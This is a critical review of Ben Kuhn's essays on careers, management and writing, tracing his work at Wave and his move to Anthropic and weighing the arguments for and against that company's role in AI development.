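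The advice also fails when quality is hard to judge. If an interview is a poor test, seeing more candidates gives a company more chances to hire someone who merely interviews well. The blogger gwern described how apple breeders can rely on a crude test, judging a new variety by a single bite, because the next seedling is almost free and losing a good one hardly matters. Few employers have as many applicants as breeders have seedlings. Kuhn knew that a searcher often can't tell whether a process is working, and that an employer never finds out how good a rejected candidate would have been.

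Losses that can't be undone are a more serious problem, and Kuhn says little about them. A bad blog post wastes an afternoon, and an investor can lose only the stake. But a payments company that hires a "maybe amazing" engineer might lose its customers' money. People who leave a good job may not find another. Kuhn answers that someone who found a job in two months can probably find an equally good one in another two. That is reasonable for an ordinary job, but in a heavy-tailed search the first good job may have been luck. He makes an exception for jobs that are outliers, but he also says people are bad at recognizing them.

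### Staring into the abyss

In *Staring into the abyss as a core life skill*, Kuhn writes that the people he most admired had a habit of thinking reasonably about things that are uncomfortable to contemplate, such as the arguments against one's religion or for leaving one's job. People put this off because they may have to admit that they were badly wrong and wasted years. But they will eventually have to admit the mistake or live with it, so Kuhn thinks they should face it right away.

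He learned this from watching Durbin. Before Kuhn joined them, Durbin and his co-founder Lincoln Quirk had built about ten social apps, dropping each one when it didn't catch on. Their next product, Sendwave, grew very fast, but when they tried to expand it, they found that mobile money in other countries was much worse than M-Pesa. In late 2015, they handed Sendwave to other employees and moved to Africa to build their own mobile-money system, rather than keep adding countries and accept a smaller market.

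Wave then gave up on three countries before it succeeded in Senegal. In one, it stopped a launch after a few weeks, though the launch seemed to be going well, because a phone company it relied on ran a competing service and could have shut Wave out. In another, people could already send instant transfers between banks, so they used Wave's agents as "a glorified ATM". Kuhn estimated that Durbin had "wasted" about five years on things Wave later abandoned, and the company over 40 employee-years.

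Kuhn's other examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (making AI systems act as their developers and users intend), had to admit that a powerful AI wouldn't automatically share human goals. Karnofsky, who founded GiveWell, first dropped its search for the best American charities, later came to doubt that the best causes were the ones with the most solid evidence, and finally shifted his own work to focus on humanity's long-term future.

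These examples illustrate the habit well but are weak evidence that it causes success. Kuhn started with people he respected and then noticed that they had changed their minds, so a founder who faced the same questions and quit a month too early wouldn't be on his list. Kuhn also writes that each time Durbin made such a decision, it was "immediately obvious" that things had improved. But he says the biggest one, the move into mobile money, wasn't obviously right even inside Wave until about 2019.

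Kuhn's advice in this essay to admit when something isn't working is also hard to follow alongside his advice in the outliers essay to keep going when the same thing fails over and over. Durbin did both by dropping individual products quickly but continuing to start new ones. Someone five years into a failing project still has to decide whether the project or the whole approach is at fault, and Kuhn offers no test for that.

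Kuhn advises people who are considering quitting their job to talk to someone, because people who think about a painful question alone tend to go in circles. The best person to talk to is close enough to ask uncomfortable questions and listens well enough to make the conversation enjoyable. A person who is always thinking about quitting won't invest in the job they have, so Kuhn suggests setting aside a day or two to decide, and then either leaving or not thinking about it again until there is plenty of new information.

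The essay ends with ten prompts, many from other people. They include what the reader would do if they had to leave their job today, and what they are avoiding because it conflicts with their self-image. One reader got more out of their own prompts, such as what their mistake would be if they were making a big one now.

Another reader liked the essay but found its message "a bit too large/grandiose", and preferred a steady practice of noticing what one avoids to "some Big Life Change thing". That seems right for most people, since they don't have a company to abandon, and Kuhn's scheduled check-ins come close to such a practice. A third reader raised a problem Kuhn hadn't covered. In a group, the person most willing to face a demoralizing task tends to get stuck with it, and this reader had begun to resent that.

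### Choosing problems and learning tools

Kuhn's essays for programmers argue against chasing prestige. In *You don't need to work on hard problems*, he argues that so many bright students want to solve "hard technical problems" because school has rewarded nothing else. School assignments are well defined and nobody can do better than an A+, so students can advance only by taking on harder ones. At work the goals are vague and some results matter thousands of times more than others, so a talented person can often do more by solving an important but easy problem.

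At Wave, for instance, fraudsters were using the app to charge other people's debit cards. Kuhn spent three hours on a statistical filter that used three-letter sequences to distinguish Kenyan names, which probably belonged to real users, from other names. The filter kept fraud under control for a year. The next year he closed the company's 2015 accounts with improvised tools and spent 20 hours a week on the phone with auditors. He wrote that, to his surprise, he was not bored.

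In *Don't Universalize from Your Own Experiences*, the programmer Chris Krycho agreed with the main point but objected that Kuhn was generalizing from one career. Krycho wrote that product work bores and sometimes enrages him, and that he would quit if assigned to it. This is a good objection against Kuhn's closing promise that important problems are "ultimately more fun", but a weaker one against his claim about impact, which doesn't depend on what anyone enjoys.

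*In defense of blub studies* gives similar advice about what to learn. "Blub" is Paul Graham's name for an imaginary, mediocre programming language, and one of Kuhn's coworkers coined "blub studies" for the dull details of everyday tools. Kuhn recommends learning these details thoroughly before taking up an obscure language or machine learning. He reasons that a programmer who doesn't understand a system can only fix it by guessing. If debugging takes half of a programmer's time and expertise makes it twice as fast, the same work takes 75 percent as long, so output rises by a third. The knowledge also applies to other tools, because widely used tools borrow ideas from one another. Kuhn couldn't make sense of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, until he read a networking textbook.

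A commenter called Verisimilitude dismissed this as "a cult of the status quo" and said that programmers should replace badly designed tools instead of memorizing their faults. Kuhn replied that he wanted to build things that were useful to people, and that he could build more of them on existing technology. That is a sufficient answer for someone with a product to ship, but if every programmer followed his advice, nobody would fix the tools.

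### Focus and speed

Kuhn failed twice as a manager before he did "an okay job" on the third attempt. In *Attention is your scarcest resource*, he blames the first failure on programming. He had only a few people to manage and wrote code the rest of the time, so his mind wandered in the shower to software design instead of his team's problems. He cites the writer Byrne Hobart, who thinks people do outstanding work only when a job takes up more than half of their attention. Nobody can give two things more than half of their attention each, so Kuhn concludes that people should choose one.

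As a programmer, Kuhn would stare at the ceiling when he was stuck instead of starting something else. As a manager, he had at most one task at a time that other people were waiting for, and limited chores to an hour a few times a week. He visited Wave's operations in Senegal because the work started to feel "a little bit fake" when he stayed away too long.

A reader named Jacob replied that some work is unpleasant and people have to force themselves to do it. Another drawback of Kuhn's rule about obligations is that he could safely forget a project only when someone else was looking after it. If everyone on a team followed the rule, nobody would look after the forgotten projects.

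In *Be impatient*, Kuhn recommends constantly asking how something could take less calendar time. He argues that people who work faster also learn faster, and that what they learn improves the next thing they do. If a team's output grows by 10 percent a year, it will be 2.6 times as large after ten years, or 6.2 times as large if faster learning doubles the growth rate to 20 percent. But some lessons can't be hurried. As a manager, Kuhn had waited months to learn whether his decisions were any good.

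His evidence is a long list of fast people and companies, such as founders who answer email quickly and successful software teams that release new code 46 times as often as weak ones. He admits many of these correlations aren't causal. One reader pointed out that nobody doubts speed is useful, and that Kuhn needed to show *impatience* makes people faster. Another, Zandra V, wrote that haste spreads flaws as quickly as successes and can make bottlenecks worse. Kuhn agreed with much of this and said he was "tendentiously" using "impatience" to mean trying to go faster without the usual foolishness. He is probably right under that definition, which leaves little to dispute.

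### Conviction and listening

*No one can teach you to have conviction* contrasts understanding a problem with understanding what other people think of it, and learning from mistakes with learning from mentors. Kuhn urges readers to do the hard thing now. A mentor can give an opinion within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a decision was right, so it is tempting to seek the mentor's approval. The title is too strong, since Kuhn wrote that nothing had helped him face hard questions more than watching Durbin do it for five years.

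In *To listen well, get curious*, Kuhn criticizes the common advice to "just listen" and repeat people's words back to them. He thinks good listeners are good because they are curious about exactly what the other person means, and that the advice only imitates how they sound. He also thinks people who seem to want only a listener have often just received bad advice from someone who didn't understand the problem.

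At Wave, for example, Kuhn suggested a default time for pair programming, in which two people write code together. A coworker objected that this was authoritarian. Kuhn knew the coworker was an anarchist and nearly attributed the objection to politics, but he kept asking questions and found that the coworker had missed the word "default."

Several commenters defended the techniques. One manager found them useful when an employee had just received terrible news. A reader trained in Nonviolent Communication, one of the methods Kuhn criticized, said that it involves guessing what a person needs, not just echoing them. Another commenter, trained in psychiatry, wrote that repeating something back can reveal that the listener misheard it. These replies suggest that the techniques are worth learning, but they also support Kuhn's view that the techniques work badly as a checklist.

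### How Kuhn writes

Kuhn explains his writing method in *Why and how to write things on the Internet*. His two main rules are to publish consistently and pay attention to feedback. He thinks anything he has said more than once in conversation is worth writing about, and his most reliable source of ideas is a remark that surprised a friend. He shows drafts to a few readers, mostly for their overall reaction, and ignores good suggestions that would take too long to implement. He also recommends plenty of examples, small jokes, and an exciting but accurate title.

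Kuhn had only about 1,500 email subscribers after more than 200 posts, but almost every new engineer at Wave mentioned the blog as one reason for their interest in the company. Less Wrong's moderators chose the outliers essay as a standard reference on its subject. The programmer Hillel Wayne used Kuhn's phrase "blub studies" as a category on his own blog. Kuhn noted that his essays on blub studies and hard problems had drawn the comment "this article is MBA-tier horseshit", but he considered them his most successful recent ones.

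The method also encourages overstatement. Manav Rathi (2025) wrote in *Be Impatient* that some of Kuhn's titles convey the argument so fully that the post itself becomes parenthetical. Such titles have no room for exceptions, and Krycho thought the essay on hard problems succeeded partly because Kuhn left exceptions out.

Most of the evidence in these essays comes from Kuhn's own career and from people he knows or admires. He once wrote a post on causal inference that, he said, implied people "basically shouldn't trust observational studies". His own observations have the same weakness and involve far fewer people. The essays are a good source of ideas to try, especially easy ones like asking more questions or reading an error message properly, but their evidence is too weak to justify a big decision like quitting a job.

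To keep good advice in mind, Kuhn starts his weekly review by rereading an essay of life advice, a different one each week. In *My favorite essays of life advice*, he explains that much good advice is easy to understand but hard to carry out, so people should find the version that suits them and reread it often. Krycho liked the idea of the review but had never managed to keep one up, because he has children and can't spend three or four quiet hours on it every weekend.

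## Why did Kuhn leave for Anthropic, and what has followed?

In early 2023 Kuhn left Wave and joined Anthropic, a company about two years old. Anthropic builds large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its chatbot, Claude, was still in private testing. The company also did research on AI alignment, such as training its models to be more helpful, less harmful and more honest.

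### The argument for leaving

Kuhn called leaving Wave the hardest decision he had made. He was as excited about the company as ever and thought most of its important work was still to come. But its engineering no longer depended on him, because colleagues could now build the product, hire people and organize teams without much of his input. His departure would hurt Wave much less than it would have in 2015, when he was its second engineer.

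He had also become worried about AI. Language models were reaching human level at new tasks faster than anyone had expected, and nobody could guarantee much about their behavior. Users could easily get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Kuhn found this "concerning but not catastrophic" in a model of that ability, but thought things would look scary if the scaling laws held even a little longer.

Scaling laws are measured regularities by which language models improve with more computing power, data and size. Researchers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A simple version is

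loss = a / Cᵇ

where C is computing power and a and b are constants fitted to past results. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11 percent, and a hundred times cuts it by 21 percent. The steadiness of the curve makes it tempting to extrapolate, but nobody can read off it the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Kuhn gave no date or probability. For the full argument he sent readers to *The Most Important Century*, a series of articles by Holden Karnofsky.

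Karnofsky's change of mind had strongly influenced Kuhn, who considered him one of the most careful thinkers he knew and had watched him go from finding the danger far-fetched to spending most of his time on it. A skeptic changing his mind is better evidence than enthusiasm from someone who already believed, but it is still testimony, and it is less persuasive to readers who don't share Kuhn's opinion of Karnofsky.

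Kuhn then looked at the organizations working on alignment and asked where his engineering leadership experience would be most useful. Anthropic was "the clear standout". He chose the problem before considering his talents, a much better order than he had followed with his old plan for proof-checking software.

### What Kuhn wasn't sure of

In the same post, Kuhn warned that he didn't strongly endorse everything Anthropic did. He disclosed that much of his excitement came from vetting by people he trusted, because he wanted to avoid feeding an "information cascade", in which each newcomer joins because others have. Many recruits may then reflect the judgment of only the first few.

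Kuhn had reason to be wary, because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to effective altruism and a stake in Anthropic, had collapsed in November 2022. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that many professional investors do surprisingly little vetting, and that effective altruists should have done better because they'd had more time to investigate FTX's founder and at least potential access to information about an early exodus from Alameda, FTX's sister company. In another comment, he called it "extremely unlikely" that FTX and Alameda had a majority of the votes at Anthropic, since companies rarely sell more than half of themselves in one funding round.

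Relying on other people's vetting also fits poorly with his essay on conviction. But someone entering a new field has to rely on others at first, and Kuhn said he intended to form his own view from first principles, though he expected that to take a while.

Kuhn's most serious reservation was that Anthropic probably sped up the race to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. He noted that the company tried to balance this against its safety work, for example by holding back its chat model. Most of the people he consulted thought Anthropic's existence was still good on balance, but some were quite uncertain.

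He'd had no such doubt about Wave, where he could be unsure how much good a cheaper money transfer did but could hardly question that it did some. If Anthropic makes the world more dangerous, a manager who makes it run better adds to the harm.

### Schedulers, rewrites and a job without a title

Kuhn first worked at Anthropic during a trial in late 2022. The company asked him to write a new scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on its cluster of computers, because the existing one was making researchers' lives hard. After watching the team for a week, Kuhn began to worry about who would maintain the new scheduler, and he suggested postponing the project. The team that owned the cluster was already overloaded, and by his account the extra maintenance would have made the project do more harm than good.

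Kuhn joined Anthropic's inference team, which runs trained models to answer requests. A couple of his colleagues soon proposed rewriting the whole service. Kuhn was skeptical, because most software rewrites fail and most people underestimate how long they take, but he knew he had little context and didn't push back hard. The rewrite took about a week and at least doubled the service's efficiency.

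Kuhn's doubts were justified about the scheduler but not about the rewrite. He had spent a week studying the scheduler problem, but he judged the rewrite by a general rule, while his colleagues knew the code. That mistake fits the warning about low-info heuristics in his essay on overconfidence.

In July 2024 Kuhn mentioned that two managers who reported to him had joined about a week earlier, and that he wasn't yet ready to trust them with their teams' plans. His essays about Anthropic don't give his title there, and his Effective Altruism Forum profile still lists him as chief technology officer of Wave. Anthropic's chief technology officer is Rahul Patil, formerly of Stripe, who oversees inference and the rest of engineering.

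### Has the trade been worth it?

Kuhn has not published the first-principles view on his blog. His *all posts* page lists eight posts between his departure from Wave and August 2026. Seven are about management and work, and in the other he recommends contra dancing, a kind of folk dance. In that post, he answers a popular San Francisco icebreaker question about how you would spend your life if AI meant that nobody had to work. He says he would do things for their own sake, especially things that are physically joyful and connect him to other people.

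In an undated forum comment, Kuhn questioned another writer's estimate of the chance that AI safety would be solved before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The estimate treated the two dates as independent, which Kuhn thought really unlikely to be true. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose safety is expected to be solved five years after AGI is built, and each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. If the dates are independent, safety comes first 36 percent of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.8, it comes first only 21 percent of the time, because the gap between them varies less.

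Others have been much more outspoken about Anthropic. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin tells its employees to think for themselves about whether the company's actions fit the goals they believe it has. He accuses it of lobbying against regulation and of mostly failing to support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He also says dozens of people work on making its models more capable because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. In November 2025 he asked staff to consider stopping that work. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the post blurred evidence and inference.

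Ngo's distinction is also useful for the shortform. People can check whether Anthropic opposed a bill, but they have to infer whether it "institutionally" cares about safety. Still, Samin's basic advice seems sound, and it is close to what Kuhn said he meant to do.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's record since 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to more capable models, but version 3, in 2026, dropped some earlier commitments. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change. A promise that a company can withdraw is a weak restraint, and anyone who relied on Karnofsky's judgment in 2023 now has to take his position at the company into account.

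Anthropic has, however, continued to withhold some models. In 2026 it gave Claude Mythos only to selected partners, a restriction that the programmer Simon Willison thought necessary. Willison writes in *359 posts tagged "anthropic"* that the company meant the model for security researchers. The restriction supports Kuhn's guess that a few more years of progress would produce models that are risky to release. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic slows the race, because a company can withhold one model while it trains the next.

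In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Schmalbach writes in *The Perceived Value of Software Engineers Is Going Down* that Amodei argued the industry should improve its models more slowly. Such an appeal probably gets more attention when it comes from a leading developer, which is one of the better arguments for having a cautious company at the frontier. But the company gives up little by making the appeal unless it leads to a slowdown.

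Settling the matter would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Kuhn's work is on the side of the trade-off that worried him. Cheaper inference lets safety researchers run more experiments, but it also lets the company serve more customers and build better models. The objection about speeding up the race therefore applies more directly to his job than to that of a colleague who only studies safety.

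### Leverage

In *Impact, agency, and taste*, Kuhn tries to explain what sets his best coworkers apart. In the general population, technical ability makes the most difference to research and engineering. But Anthropic hires only people with a great deal of technical ability, so it explains less of the difference between them. Their eventual limit is leverage, the impact they get per hour. This reasoning depends on the hiring bar, so a programmer who couldn't pass Anthropic's interviews might still gain most from getting better at programming.

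Some high-leverage work is dull. Fixing a small annoyance in a tool can save hundreds of users hours of trouble. Kuhn says the most senior researchers and managers are the most obsessive about looking through 100 to 1,000 individual pieces of data for anything odd, though it sounds like a junior employee's job, and that they often find severe problems. Other high-leverage work starts as a small bet, as did Claude's character and its ability to operate a computer, which each began as a fraction of one person's time. A reader asked which kinds of project have little leverage, and the essay would be more useful if it named some.

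#### Agency

Kuhn divides the skill of finding such work into agency and taste. Agency is the initiative to start something and the persistence to finish it. He advises people to work backward from the root goal, as he did with the scheduler, because whoever assigned a task has less time to think about it and knows fewer of the details than the person doing it.

Kuhn also tells them not to wait for encouragement. If everyone could see that a project had high leverage, somebody would already have done it, so the ones that remain tend to look doubtful. Someone he knew proposed finding faulty machines in a data center by sorting every message their operating systems logged. Others expected this to take a team several quarters. The man did it in a couple of months because he could concentrate on boring work, and Kuhn recalls that it saved hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

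Kuhn suggests that people tell colleagues what they intend to do, leaving room for objections, rather than ask for approval. He admits that some of these projects will fail, so people should do safer work alongside them. Suppose a project takes 20 hours and has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000. On average it saves 100 hours, which is more than a certain saving of 60. But nine times out of ten it saves nothing, and after a few failures colleagues may stop trusting the engineer's choices.

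Kuhn calls the other half of agency "making success inevitable". Suppose two people each want to finish a project by the end of the month. The first gets people started right away. The second lists everything that has to happen, schedules it backward from the deadline, checks that there are enough people, decides what to cut if work falls behind, and raises the alarm at the first delay. Someone else has to keep watching the first person's project, while everyone else can stop worrying about the second's. Kuhn thinks people like the second are rare, and that their number usually limits how many things a company can do at once.

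#### Taste

Taste is a good intuition for what will work. Kuhn usually sees people develop it first for how to solve a problem, and later for which problems to choose. He thinks it consists of good predictions and good search habits, so he recommends asking, before each decision, what will happen under each option. One of his role models asks him this whenever he wants advice, and the question often makes him realize something new.

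Few people have good taste in everything, and Kuhn thinks many underestimate their own taste because they expect it to feel like being smart. In his experience, it feels as if everyone else is "mysteriously" bad at something. He advises readers to look for things other people seem strangely bad at.

That is a good way to find candidates, but a person with bad taste also thinks everyone else is getting it wrong. Good taste differs from bad in whether the person's predictions come true. Kuhn recommends going back to check the predictions only "for bonus points", but a confident reader needs that step more than any other.

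In the essay, Kuhn also stops early when working backward from goals. His root goals are things like keeping the cluster working well, but he joined Anthropic to help the arrival of advanced AI go well for society. An employee who followed the method all the way would have to ask whether a faster cluster serves that goal, which Kuhn doesn't discuss.

### Running a crisis

Kuhn writes that he spent his few most productive weeks at Anthropic on urgent projects, clearing his schedule to coordinate them for six or more hours a day. *How I've run major projects* (2025) is the only essay from his Anthropic years that he features on his front page. Its main claim is that the hard part of a large project is usually finding out what is going on.

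Kuhn gives the example of preparing to train a model. New chips arrived and performed worse than expected, so the company supplying the computing power began a large debugging effort. It turned out that Anthropic had given the supplier's engineers an outdated benchmark, so they had been working on the wrong improvements. After the two companies agreed on the same test code, they went through repeated rounds of fixing and testing. Kuhn called his counterpart at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. every day to shorten each round.

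He recommends writing a detailed plan, mainly so that people notice early when they fall behind. Three months before the release of a new implementation of a model, the team could see from such a plan that time would be very tight, and another team lent them someone. The finish was still frantic, because they had badly underestimated several parts and been "too cowardly" to allow enough slack. The example is more convincing than a pure success would be because it shows the limits of planning as well as the benefits.

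He also keeps a ranked list of his biggest open questions and has people work on several at once. With more than about ten people, he can't follow everything, so he delegates whole goals, such as getting two versions of a model to score the same on tests. He avoids delegating checklists because someone who knows only the steps can't tell when one has become pointless.

### Trust and the division of leadership

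Delegating whole goals works only if people trust each other. In *Trust as a bottleneck to growing teams quickly*, Kuhn argues that a lack of trust is often reasonable, as with his two new managers, who had barely got their laptops working. It still adds work, because someone has to check what was done and someone else has to make it easy to check. He once saw engineers build something they considered unnecessary because getting permission to drop it would have taken longer. About 25 people at Anthropic were able to split up an urgent debugging job because they trusted each other's competence.

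Growth makes this harder because doubling the staff roughly quadruples the number of relationships. A group of 25 has 300 pairs of people, and a group of 50 has 1,225. Kuhn's remedies include trial tasks, frequent feedback and admitting early when something is going badly. He also praises Amodei's hour-long strategy talks, held roughly every two weeks, which help employees build a mental "Dario simulator" to consult when he is busy. One reader of *Trust as a bottleneck to growing teams quickly* replied that partial trust helps much less than full trust, since checking even a few details takes a lot of context. Another took the essay as a reason not to grow fast at all, an option Kuhn doesn't weigh because he takes rapid growth as given.

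A week later he published *Categories of leadership on technical teams*, which divides a leader's job into four parts. Overall direction means choosing the right goals, people management means hiring and coaching, project management means keeping work moving, and technical leadership means answering for the quality of the work. Companies often give all four to their strongest engineer, who then tends to do badly at one or more, most often people management. Kuhn describes several ways to split them up, including these:

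| Responsibility | Anthropic's inference team | Anthropic's interpretability team, at first | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | Managers | Chris Olah | Product managers |
| People management | Managers | Shan Carter | Product managers, with help from technical leads |
| Project management | Managers and the leads of smaller groups | Shan Carter | Product managers |
| Technical leadership | Several senior engineers | Chris Olah | Technical leads |

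The interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models, and Olah set its direction because choosing what to investigate depended on a researcher's intuition. At Wave, product managers often had no technical background. Kuhn thinks this worked because the company's software was relatively simple while its operations were complex, and because the managers got on very well with their technical leads.
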